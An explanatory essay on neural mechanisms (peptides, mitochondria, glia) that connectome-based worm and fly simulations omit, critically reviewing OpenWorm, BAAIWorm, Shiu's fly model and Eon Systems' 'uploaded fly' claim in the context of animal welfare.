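In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped where peptide signals could travel in the whole worm. They used laboratory tests of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and kept the combinations in which a low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor. This left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They then looked up which neurons use each gene and drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide and the second has its receptor.

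They also had to decide how far peptides drift, and they judged this partly from the positions of the cells. One peptide comes only from a pair of neurons whose fibres lie in one layer of the worm's main nerve bundle, but neurons in every layer have its receptor. Unless most of those receptors are useless, the peptide must cross between layers.

Even when the researchers allowed connections only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, the peptide map contained 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs of neurons with a peptide connection, or roughly 1,500 pairs, also have a chemical synapse.

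Peptides also connect neurons that are isolated in the synaptic map. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, so they would do nothing in a copy built only from chemical synapses. Yet destroying them kills the worm. They have receptors for many peptides, some of which come only from elsewhere in the body. The neurons of the feeding organ have few wired links to the rest of the nervous system, but at least 90% of their incoming peptide connections come from outside the organ.

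Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred this map from genes and laboratory tests, whereas Randi and colleagues measured responses in living animals. The map shows possible connections, some of which may never operate, because a neuron can have the gene for a peptide without releasing enough of it to affect a particular neighbour. But the real network may also be denser than the map, because Ripoll-Sánchez's team used strict thresholds and many receptors still have no known peptide.

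Adding these signals to a simulation would take little computing. With 92 pairings and 302 neurons, a program would need at most 92 × 302 = 27,784 numbers to record how strongly each peptide was acting on each neuron. The hard part is finding out how much peptide each neuron releases, how far it spreads and what it does on arrival.

### States that last

Chemical signals also put an animal into states that last much longer than any single stimulus. On a patch of food, *C. elegans* alternates between roaming, when it travels quickly, and dwelling, when it stays in a small area. Each state can last minutes. Steven Flavell and colleagues reported in 2013 that serotonin starts and prolongs dwelling, while a neuropeptide called PDF starts and prolongs roaming. Mutants that couldn't make serotonin roamed more, and mutants without the PDF receptor dwelled more.

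Monoamines are well suited to changing the state of a whole nervous system. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) reports that the worm's monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few neurons broadcasting to many others. The peptide network instead has a densely connected core that includes more than half the worm's neurons, though researchers have linked some of the best-connected ones, such as AVK and PVT, to sleep and arousal.

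The timing of release can matter as much as the chemical. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe FLP-20, a peptide that touch-sensing neurons release. A burst of it after a touch makes the worm more alert for a short time. Without any change in wiring, steady release from the same neurons maintains a long-term adjustment in the worm's sense of smell, and this adjustment changes when the worm loses its sense of touch.

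In the fruit fly, about two dozen neurons that project to the dorsal fan-shaped body help control sleep. When they are active, the fly tends to sleep. Dopamine inhibits them by changing the potassium channels in their membranes, which helps keep the fly awake. Researchers understand what controls these neurons better than how they produce sleep. In *Recurrent Circuitry for Balancing Sleep Need and Sleep* (2018), Donlea, Pimentel and colleagues proposed that the neurons release a peptide, allatostatin-A, which quiets cells that respond to visual input and control walking. The review *Sleep regulation in Drosophila* cites later work that found no trace of this peptide in the sleep neurons, so a simulated fly based on the 2018 proposal might need to be revised.

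Lasting states matter for welfare because they resemble moods more than reflexes do. If a worm's life can go well or badly, how well it goes may depend partly on how long the worm spends in each state, and a copy stuck in one state would not reproduce this. According to the review *Connectomes*, a simulation based on a connectome runs "under assumed dynamics in a single state". But as with the fly's lasting response to shadows, persistence alone is not decisive evidence of feeling, and nobody has shown that roaming and dwelling feel different to a worm.

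### When a wiring diagram is enough

A modeller who knew the strength of every connection would still need to know the properties of each neuron, because two neurons can respond differently to the same input if one is more excitable.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested how much this matters using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stood in for a living nervous system, and a "student" network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones.

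An example with two neurons shows why this can work. Each neuron has one connection, to the other, and multiplies its input by a factor called its gain:

next activity of neuron 1 = *g*<sub>1</sub> × activity of neuron 2

next activity of neuron 2 = *g*<sub>2</sub> × activity of neuron 1

The wiring gives us these equations but not the gains, so it doesn't tell us what the network will do. If both gains are 0.5, any activity dies away, and if both are 1.2, it grows. Suppose both neurons start at 1, and an experimenter who records only neuron 1 sees it go from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. The first change shows that *g*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5. The third value is *g*<sub>1</sub> × *g*<sub>2</sub>, so *g*<sub>2</sub> must be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The experimenter can now work out that neuron 2 went from 1 to 1.6 and then to 0.8, without recording it. Someone who didn't know the wiring couldn't do this, because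 neuron 1 might be responding to itself or to a third neuron.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that in larger networks, recordings from a few neurons let the student predict the rest well above chance. Without the connectome, the predictions failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the number of neurons in the network. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall in mixtures of three patterns, the dimensionality is three, and a few well-chosen recordings may be enough. Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons are most useful to record.

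This suggests that a modeller might not need proportionally more recordings to copy a fly, even though it has far more neurons than the worm. Two of the teacher networks used real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement in the larva and the other from the circuit behind the adult's sense of direction.

However, the teachers were also simulations, and the student was given all the connections that affected them. A living worm has many influences that the wiring diagram omits, and the poor fit that Randi and colleagues got when they adjusted only wired connections suggests that these influences matter. An experimenter could add the peptide map to the student's wiring and try again. Recordings made in one state might still fail to predict activity in another, because serotonin or dopamine can change the gains. Predictions can also be well above chance and still be far from exact.

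Knowing what a circuit is for can make up for some of the missing recordings. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave a network the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained it to detect motion. The trained network predicted many responses that other researchers had measured in real flies, even though it left out electrical synapses and neuromodulation. This is strong evidence that wiring can be enough for some circuits. But the method needs a known task, and it would be hard to specify one for whatever makes an experience unpleasant.

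### Spikes that might protect the cell

A neuron also must keep itself supplied with energy. Its mitochondria, small structures inside the cell, pass electrons from food along a chain of proteins to oxygen. This pumps protons across a membrane, and as the protons flow back, they power the production of ATP, the cell's fuel. Some electrons escape from the chain and form reactive oxygen species, which can damage the cell.

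Electrons escape from the electron transport chain when a cell is working hard, because so many are passing through. They can also escape when the cell is doing too little. If it isn't using its ATP, it runs out of the ADP it needs to make more, the chain backs up, and the waiting electrons leak. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, proposed that neurons prevent this backup by firing, since a spike uses ATP and gets the chain moving again. If so, some of the activity that researchers call spontaneous would serve to prevent electron leaks.

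This was a modelling study. Chintaluri and Vogels gave each simulated neuron a "metabolic signal":

signal = level of reactive oxygen species × (ATP level − ATP level at which those species are scarcest)

The signal is positive when a neuron has too much unspent ATP and negative when it has too little. A high enough value makes the neuron fire, and a low enough value stops it from firing even if other neurons excite it. In a simulated network of 10,000 neurons, a similar signal kept activity going after the researchers switched off all outside input. The network fell silent at first, but then unspent energy made a few neurons fire, and they set off the others. The resulting bursts resembled some that experimenters have seen in living tissue.

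If the proposal is right, a spike doesn't always carry information about the animal's surroundings, and a copy without metabolism may be quiet when the animal's brain is active. Chintaluri and Vogels acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. When they wrote, researchers had seen reactive oxygen species rise at low demand in other cells, such as heart cells, but not in neurons. They suggest testing the proposal directly by silencing Purkinje cells, which are neurons that fire spontaneously. The cells should then build up ATP and reactive oxygen species, and die sooner.

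### Mitochondria and the pressure to sleep

The best evidence that metabolism can control firing comes from the fly's sleep neurons. Gero Miesenböck's group at Oxford found that these neurons sense escaped electrons through Hyperkinetic, part of a potassium channel. The electrons damage fats in the cell's membranes, and the products of this damage change Hyperkinetic's chemical state. The neuron then fires more readily, and the fly sleeps.

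In later experiments from the same group, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues kept flies awake for a night and compared gene activity in single brain cells (*Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, 2025). In the sleep neurons, almost all the genes that had become more active help mitochondria produce energy. This pattern did not appear in two other groups of neurons, or in the rest of the brain's cells taken together. The sleep neurons also contained about 1.2 times as much ATP as those of rested flies, and their mitochondria had broken into smaller pieces.

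To test whether those changes caused sleepiness or resulted from sleep loss, the researchers gave some flies proteins that let protons leak back across the membrane without making ATP. The mitochondria then need more electrons to make the same amount of ATP, which leaves fewer to escape. These flies slept less. Other flies received a light-driven proton pump. Light then supplies energy that electrons would otherwise have supplied, which leaves a surplus of electrons. These flies slept more. The controls included flies that had the pump but had not eaten retinal, which the pump needs to work.

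Changing the shape of the mitochondria also changed sleep. When the researchers made them break apart, flies slept less and didn't catch up after a night without sleep. When they made them fuse, flies slept more and were harder to wake. The same changes in the two other groups of neurons had no effect on sleep. For one of those groups, the Kenyon cells, *Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep* offers another explanation. Some Kenyon cells promote sleep and others promote waking, so opposite effects might have cancelled out.

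The effect of mitochondria on firing depends on the type of neuron, so a modeller couldn't use a single rule for the whole brain. Rosa, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in a preprint, *Reverse electron transfer at mitochondrial complex I restrains dopaminergic neuron activity*, that in young flies electrons flowing backwards at the first protein complex in the chain make dopamine neurons less active, which promotes sleep. In the sleep neurons, the leak has the opposite effect and makes them more active.

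The experiments by Sarnataro and colleagues don't establish their much broader claim that sleep may be an inescapable consequence of using oxygen for energy. The researchers manipulated a small group of specialised cells in one species, and counted a fly as asleep when it had not moved for more than five minutes.

For the simulated fly, the lesson is mixed. These experiments support Seth's claim that what a neuron does is bound up with keeping itself alive. But a program could reproduce the effect on sleep with a number for each sleep neuron:

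next sleep pressure = sleep pressure + build-up while awake − relief while asleep

A high value would make the neuron fire more. The simulated fly would sleep, and would sleep longer after sleeping badly, even though no electrons would be damaging anything. Seth and the functionalists disagree about whether the fly must be at real risk of harm to feel tired, and both sides can accept every result in these experiments.

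### Anaesthetics, glia and electrical fields

General anaesthetics abolish experience in people, so finding out what they disrupt in a small animal could narrow down what its feelings depend on, if it has any. Anaesthetic gases such as isoflurane stop worms and flies from moving, and studies of mutant worms provide clues about how. Philip Morgan and Margaret Sedensky found that worms with a defect in the first protein complex of the mitochondrial electron chain stop moving at unusually low doses. In 1999, Bruno van Swinderen and colleagues found that one mutation in syntaxin, a protein that helps neurons release chemicals at synapses, makes worms resistant to isoflurane.

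Recordings suggest that isoflurane disrupts how neurons work together rather than simply switching them off. When Mehraj Awal and colleagues imaged neurons in the worm's head, a moderate dose left many of them active but disrupted their coordination. In flies, a 2018 study by Dror Cohen, van Swinderen and Naotsugu Tsuchiya found that isoflurane weakened signals from the centre of the brain back to visual areas more than signals in the other direction. The fly result fits the view that experience depends on feedback.

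The anaesthetic experiments on worms and flies are still weak evidence about feeling. Anaesthetics act on many proteins, and a loss of coordination would stop an animal from moving properly whether or not it felt anything. Anaesthetics also stop a Venus flytrap from closing, and few people conclude from this that the plant is conscious. We could learn much more from the experiments if we already knew that worms and flies have feelings.

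Glia affect behaviour in the worm as well as in the fly. Some worm glia wrap around the sensory ending of the harm-detecting neuron ASH. Duo Duan and colleagues reported in 2020 that these cells detect some repellent odours themselves and inhibit ASH, which helps the worm get used to the smell. A copy with all 302 neurons but no glia would keep reacting for too long. If reacting to a repellent feels bad, getting used to it presumably makes the worm feel better, so leaving out glia could affect a copy's welfare as well as its accuracy.

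There is also good evidence that electrical fields affect a fly's sense of smell. Each of the tiny hairs a fly smells with usually contains two or more neurons. Chih-Ying Su and colleagues found in 2012 that when one neuron in a hair responds strongly, its neighbour fires less, even though no synapse connects them. This is probably because current from one cell changes the voltage around the other. The effect was strong enough to change how flies responded to odours. It is much less clear whether fields have a similar effect inside the brain, and the rhythms that interest Godfrey-Smith could be a by-product of signals that travel through synapses.

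### What a model could capture

The table's right-hand column covers how each mechanism affects neural activity and behaviour, not whether a model that captured the effect would feel anything.

| Mechanism | What it does | Evidence that behaviour or internal state depends on it | Could a variable capture its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides outside synapses | Carry signals between neurons, including unconnected ones | Some responses vanish in worms that can't release dense-core vesicles (Randi and colleagues) | Yes, with a level for each peptide and a sensitivity for each neuron, once someone measures them |
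| Serotonin and PDF in the worm | Start and prolong dwelling and roaming | Mutants divide their time differently | Yes, with slowly changing levels that alter how neurons respond |
| Dopamine in the fly | Inhibits neurons that promote sleep | Activating certain dopamine neurons keeps flies awake | Yes, in the same way |
| Each neuron's own excitability | Determines how it responds to its input | Networks with the same wiring can behave differently (models only) | Yes, and recordings from a few neurons may reveal the values |
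| Surplus electrons in mitochondria | Make the fly's sleep neurons fire more | Raising or lowering the surplus changes sleep in opposite directions (Sarnataro and colleagues) | Yes for sleep, with a level that builds up during waking |
| Spikes that use up spare energy | Protect neurons from reactive oxygen species | None directly; the proposal comes from models | Yes, with one metabolic variable for each neuron |
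| Targets of anaesthetics | Release chemicals at synapses and supply energy | Mutations change the dose that stops a worm | Partly; predicting the effect of a new drug would need molecular detail |
| Glia | Inhibit a neuron that detects harm in the worm | Worms get used to some odours less well without this inhibition | Yes, with extra units |
| Electrical fields | Let neighbouring smell neurons in the fly inhibit each other | The inhibition alters responses to odours | Yes, as an inhibitory term, though the computer would not have the field |

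These experiments show that the mechanisms matter to how the nervous system functions. No experiment has shown that any of them matters to feeling.

More data alone would not settle whether a worm's peptides produce feelings or only movements. Blocking all of them would change the worm's behaviour in either case. A device that supplied the missing signals would restore the behaviour, but it would raise the same dispute as Chalmers's silicon chips, over whether the replacement preserves feeling.

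## What existing simulations of worms and flies reproduce

Existing simulations leave out most of the chemistry that experiments on living neurons have revealed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) says that modellers still largely omit neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons respond. It also says that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Modellers have therefore made very different choices about which data to use, how to describe a neuron and which unknown values to fit.

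### Two attempts at a whole worm

OpenWorm is an open-source project to emulate the worm, and volunteers did much of the work. They wanted the simulated neurons and muscles to produce crawling without anyone programming the movement. One of their programs, Sibernetic, represents the body as elastic and liquid particles, with muscles that contract on command. Another, c302, builds the nervous system from the connectome. Users can choose simple neurons that only add up their inputs, or more realistic ones with ion channels, the pores in the membrane through which current flows.

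OpenWorm had difficulty joining the simulated nervous system to the body. In early demonstrations, the virtual worm swam because its makers sent a wave of contractions along its muscles, not because the simulated neurons produced one. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of the project's founders, used a simplified connectome to drive a Lego robot that stopped when it came near an obstacle, but he had to decide how activity in the worm's motor neurons should turn the robot's wheels. OpenWorm has produced useful tools but not a complete simulated worm, largely because nobody has measured most of the connection strengths and electrical properties that such a simulation needs.

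Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated fewer neurons in more detail in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. Their model, BAAIWorm, has 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. It divides each neuron's branches into short compartments, each with its own voltage V. In simplified form:

C × (rate of change of V) = current from synapses + current from neighbouring compartments − current lost through ion channels

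C is the compartment's capacitance, which determines how much current it takes to change its voltage. Because different parts of a cell can have different voltages, this kind of model could represent the processing within a single neuron that helps the worm steer towards a smell.

The researchers fitted the ion channels to electrical recordings from a few types of neuron, then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together about as much as it does in the same pairs in living worms. They also had to fit the link between the motor neurons and the muscles. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, the model zigzagged towards food as real worms do, and altering the structure of its nervous system changed its neural activity and its movement.

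The zigzagging is weak evidence that the model works like a worm, since a few lines of code can also climb a gradient. Altering the model's nervous system could provide much better evidence if the effects matched those of the same changes in living worms. But because the model's connections are fitted to recorded activity, it may match the recordings even if it lacks some of the worm's chemistry. If a peptide makes the activity of two neurons rise and fall together, the fitting procedure can produce the same pattern by strengthening a synapse. BAAIWorm has no peptide signals, and its connections don't change with experience.

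Zanichelli and colleagues say that worm models with bodies now reproduce specific behaviours. Experiments that use light to switch neurons on and off may provide better data. Some researchers have proposed using this method to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would replace much of the guesswork in both projects.

### A fly brain with identical neurons

Philip Shiu and colleagues included almost the whole fly brain but made every neuron very simple. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes their model, which they built from the FlyWire map. Accounts of its size vary between about 125,000 and 140,000 neurons, with about 50 million synapses. Each neuron follows the *leaky integrate-and-fire* equation:

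τ × dV/dt = (V<sub>rest</sub> − V) + input

V is the neuron's voltage, V<sub>rest</sub> is the level it returns to without input, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is changing. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Mineault explains that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold and time constant. They calculated the strength of each connection as

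strength = sign × number of synapses × *k*

The constant *k* is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers set it by trial and error. The sign is positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. The signs are also partly guesswork, because they depend on which chemical each neuron releases, and a machine-learning program predicted this from microscope images, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

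In this example with invented values, a neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, τ is 20 milliseconds and *k* is 0.3 millivolts. Neuron A has 20 excitatory synapses onto it, so each spike from A adds 6 millivolts. B has 10 excitatory synapses, so each of its spikes adds 3 millivolts, and C has 10 inhibitory synapses, so each of its spikes subtracts 3. In each 5 milliseconds, about a quarter (5/20) of the voltage above rest leaks away.

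| Time (ms) | Voltage left after the leak | Spikes arriving | New voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 6.0 | Doesn't fire |
| 5 | 4.5 | None | 4.5 | Doesn't fire |
| 10 | 3.4 | A and C | 6.4 | Doesn't fire |
| 15 | 4.8 | B | 7.8 | Fires and resets to 0 |
| 20 | 0 | B | 3.0 | Doesn't fire |

At 10 milliseconds, the inhibition from C keeps the neuron from firing. The spike from B at 15 milliseconds makes it fire only because earlier inputs have not fully leaked away, and the same input 5 milliseconds later isn't enough. The equation also implies that a neuron with no input stays at rest, so all of the model's neurons could be silent until someone stimulated them. But a living fly's brain is always active.

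Shiu's team tested the model mainly on feeding. They switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar and followed the activity through several synapses to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model predicted which neurons would become active along the way, and which of them would make the proboscis extend if activated without sugar. The researchers then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies. They also tested the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

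The 91% accuracy figure later used in publicity comes from these tests. Троицкий вариант — Наука explains that researchers could compare 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and that about 149 of them (91%) were correct. Excluding the experiments with light, the figure is 84%. The 91% therefore measures how often the model was right about taste and antennal cleaning, not how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

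A score like this also depends on how easy the predictions are. If nine out of ten neurons did nothing when activated, a model that always predicted no effect would score 90%. But such a model could not predict the steps in a feeding circuit, and it is impressive that Shiu's team predicted them from the wiring and a single fitted constant.

The fly simulation succeeded on a very different test from the one Randi and colleagues used for the worm, in which a simulation based on wiring predicted responses worse than the average did. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, including pairs that communicate mainly through peptides. Shiu's team mostly tested whether neurons in two well-studied circuits had certain effects. The results may not conflict, since wiring may be a good guide to circuits like these but not to the rest of the nervous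 system.

The simple equation also limits what the model can represent. Each connection only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, so dopamine can't make a cell more excitable or change the strength of another synapse. Nothing in the model represents hunger, so the model's response to sugar would be the same for a starved fly as for a well-fed one.

### A visual system trained to detect motion

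Lappalainen and colleagues also started with the fly's wiring, but they fitted many more of the unknown values. Their model covers 64 cell types in the visual system and contains tens of thousands of neurons. Its neurons have a similar leak but send continuously varying signals instead of spikes. Neurons of the same type share fitted properties.

They set those values by training the network to detect motion, and the trained network then predicted responses reported in about 25 independent studies. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the model doesn't represent any particular fly. The researchers combined many examples of a repeating circuit into a template and used it across the visual field. The model also covers only vision, so it can represent a shadow moving overhead but has no circuit that could make the shadow frightening.

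### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems combined both fly models with a virtual body. On 7 March it released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, pausing to clean itself and eating banana. A brain-shaped cloud of dots flickered beside the fly.

The next day, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive claimed "91% behavior accuracy" and called the result "a real uploaded animal" (Andregg, 2026). He acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that FlyWire had mapped a brain without a body. He said that nobody knew what the fly experienced, but that Eon took the possibility of experience seriously and was working to give the fly a rich environment. He later told a reporter that he and his collaborators thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense, because it could smell, see and taste.

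On 10 March the company published a more cautious technical account. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project as an integration of published components. The brain was Shiu's model, with input from the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body was NeuroMechFly, which other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly and which has 87 joints. Eon's contribution was to connect them in a loop:

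1. Something in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of neural activity.
3. The program reads a few neurons that carry commands from the brain. For example, oDN1 determines forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, and MN9 controls feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movement for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

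The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model could tell the body to go forward without coordinating its six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord do this work. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that Eon simulated none of them. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. But a fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and Eon used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body.

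The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, therefore says the connectome acted as a switch that turned on walking and grooming routines in the body model. A controller that already keeps a body balanced can turn a badly timed signal into a normal-looking step. The foundation adds that the flickering neural activity came from the separate visual model, not from the brain model that controlled the fly. Eon itself calls this visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

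Preserving Hope suggests that Eon could have replaced the connectome with a few rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would have looked much the same. The brain model does calculate how a signal from sugar-sensing neurons reaches MN9, and the 2024 experiments support some of that calculation. But the video adds almost no evidence that the model works like a fly's brain.

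Some of Eon's advisers objected to the claim. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, says his "most important (unheeded) advice" was not to announce an upload without very good evidence. He argued in a public statement that researchers still lack a catalogue of the electrical and molecular dynamics of each type of neuron and synapse in the fly. He thinks a true upload is probably years or decades away.

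Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading, so a simplified model could be a partial upload. Preserving Hope answers that, by that standard, Shiu's model would already have been a partial upload before Eon used it, as would any model based on some of an animal's wiring. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he concedes that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and says he might prefer to call it an embodied model. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, no peer-reviewed paper had described Eon's integration by mid-October.

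Calling the system a partial upload does not make it more likely to feel anything. Its ability to respond to smell, light and taste does not either, since a smoke alarm can detect smoke without experiencing it. It is also hard to see how a rich environment would benefit this fly, because its connections never change and it has no hunger, tiredness or arousal. What happens to the simulated brain affects its later responses only through activity still passing between its neurons.

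### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a simulated fly's walking is weak evidence that the brain model attached to it is accurate. In their preprint, *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulated nervous system based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body through an additional artificial network. They kept the worm's network fixed and trained the additional one by reward until the fly's legs moved like those of a real fly.

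The simulated fly walked with input from a worm's network, although a worm has no legs. Троицкий вариант — Наука notes that a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. The worm's network provided activity that changed over time, and the trained network turned that activity into steps.

Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that a random network connected in the same way might make the fly walk too. The Transmitter reports that Eon also trained its system by reward, but the company says it chose the mappings by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. In either case, the ability to walk did not come from the copied brain.

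The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed with its warning but criticised the experiment. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network could replace the worm network, but they had not tested this. One reviewer asked them to try random networks and to shuffle the connectome. Another thought the result might mean more than it seemed to, because worms also move rhythmically and the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits to move the fly's legs.

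The same reviewer asked how the researchers would have discovered that their model was wrong if they hadn't known it contained a worm's brain. Shuffling the connectome would help answer this. If a scrambled fly brain controlled the virtual body as well as the correctly wired one, the behaviour would be no evidence that the model had captured anything specific to the fly's wiring. Much worse behaviour after scrambling would show that the wiring at least affects the result.

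### Testing the copy as well as its behaviour

Zanichelli and colleagues separate the question of whether a model is an emulation from the question of how faithful it is, meaning how closely its predictions match the animal. A very simple connectome model might therefore count as an emulation, but a poor one. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, co-authored the report and so helped set out a stricter standard several months before the company announced its upload.

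The critics mainly propose comparing what happens inside the copy and inside a living fly. One good test would use the ring of neurons that serves as a fly's internal compass. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves around the ring. An experimenter could turn the simulated fly by 90 degrees and check whether the patch moved about a quarter of the way round. A program that followed Preserving Hope's three rules would fail this test because it has no ring.

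The Carboncopies Foundation also wants researchers to check the copy's neural activity when it isn't performing a task. This matters for welfare because an animal might feel something while doing very little. A copy tested only while it walks and eats could have the wrong neural activity, or none, while it rests.

Researchers could also test a simulated fly by depriving it of food or injuring it, then checking whether its behaviour and neural activity change in the same way and for as long as a real fly's do. Eon's fly would fail these tests without substantial changes.

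The most demanding test is whether a simulation reproduces an individual's memories. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and see whether the simulated copy avoids the smell without further training. Existing brain maps, called connectomes, are probably not enough for this because they don't record the exact strengths of connections. Carboncopies Foundation argues that a copy without an individual's memories is a generic model rather than an upload.

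Memory is important for preserving a particular animal, but much less so for determining whether a simulation can suffer. A simulation of a generic fly could in principle feel pain without memories of any earlier life, so it could deserve moral concern even if it failed the test for an upload.

Researchers can't yet run all of these tests thoroughly. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers also very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual. The first standardised tests measure how well models predict future neural activity from earlier recordings and the wiring map. The report recommends adding tests of behaviour in a body and of responses to controlled interference, such as switching off a neuron.

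Someone who thinks the right computation is enough for feeling should worry much more about a copy that passed all of these tests than about Eon's fly. In Seth's strong scenario, passing the tests would show only that the simulation was accurate.

### A punishment signal in a video game

The simulated flies that hobbyists had playing video games in September 2026 used the male connectome, which has about 166,700 neurons, but the connectome often contributed little to their play. For example, Mineault reports that the programmer of a fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said the fly had learned a single track and hardly used its vision.

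A demonstration by the programmer Alex Wormuth is more relevant to welfare. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how Wormuth connected the simulated brain to the shooting game *Doom*. His program turned each frame into signals for the fly's visual neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player's character. When the character took damage, the program stimulated two neurons that release dopamine.

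PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that this punishment signal changed the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, where flies form learned associations, so in principle the simulated fly could learn to avoid whatever led to the damage. But Wormuth warned that he had no evidence it was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed tests of conditioning.

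Of the systems described here, Wormuth's comes closest to having a state that is bad for the fly, but it is weak evidence of suffering because a training signal can work without any feeling. Wormuth also chose to trigger the signal when the fly took damage. If he had connected it to winning instead, the same simulated neurons would have "punished" the fly for winning.

### Which kind of copy each system is

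The clearest behavioural copy is the virtual fly that DeepMind researchers helped build in 2025. Janelia Research Campus' *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* explains that its controller learned to imitate real flies. The digital sphinx is also a behavioural copy, even though it contains a connectome, because its makers trained it to reproduce fly behaviour without copying the fly's brain.

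| System | Nearest kind of copy | What its makers fitted or trained | States that might relate to valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual fly from Janelia and DeepMind | Behavioural | The whole controller | A reward during training, but no known state that represents how the fly is doing |
| Digital sphinx | Behavioural | The network between the worm's neurons and the fly's body | None |
| OpenWorm | Connectome, unfinished | Connection strengths and cell properties, depending on the version | Neurons that detect harm, but no established mood or feeling of hunger |
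| BAAIWorm | Connectome, with ion channels | Ion channels, connection strengths and the link to the muscles | Attraction to food, but no hunger |
| Shiu's brain model | Connectome | One constant for all connection strengths | Responses to sweet and bitter tastes, but no hunger |
| Visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues | Connectome, for vision only | Properties of neurons and connections | None |
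| Eon's fly | Connectome brain with behavioural controllers | The controllers, with links to the brain chosen by hand | The same taste responses as in Shiu's model |
| Wormuth's *Doom* fly | Connectome, with added learning | Links between the game and the brain, chosen by hand | A punishment signal that changes connections |

None of these systems reproduces an animal molecule by molecule. BAAIWorm comes closest because it models ion channels, but it leaves out the worm's peptides and the metabolism that keeps its cells alive.

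The responses to taste in Shiu's model are a better starting point for representing valence than Wormuth's punishment signal, because they follow the fly's own wiring. Sugar makes the simulated fly more likely to extend its proboscis, and bitter tastes make it less likely. But a reflex could produce the same responses without any feeling. Adding a hunger variable would make the simulated fly behave more like a living one, but someone would still have to show that hunger was bad for it.

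## How to weigh and treat a simulated animal under uncertainty

The builders of a simulated fly have to decide how to treat it before anyone knows whether it can feel. Surveys can at least show how opinions differ among people who have thought about such questions.

### What informed people believe

In late 2020, a survey went out to 7,685 philosophers, most in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. About 1,090 answered a question about which groups have at least some conscious members.

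| Group | Accepted or leaned towards consciousness | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% |
| Current AI systems (in 2020) | 3% | 82% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% |

More philosophers accepted consciousness in future AI than in flies, but the two claims are hard to compare because a single conscious machine at any time in the future would make the claim about AI true.

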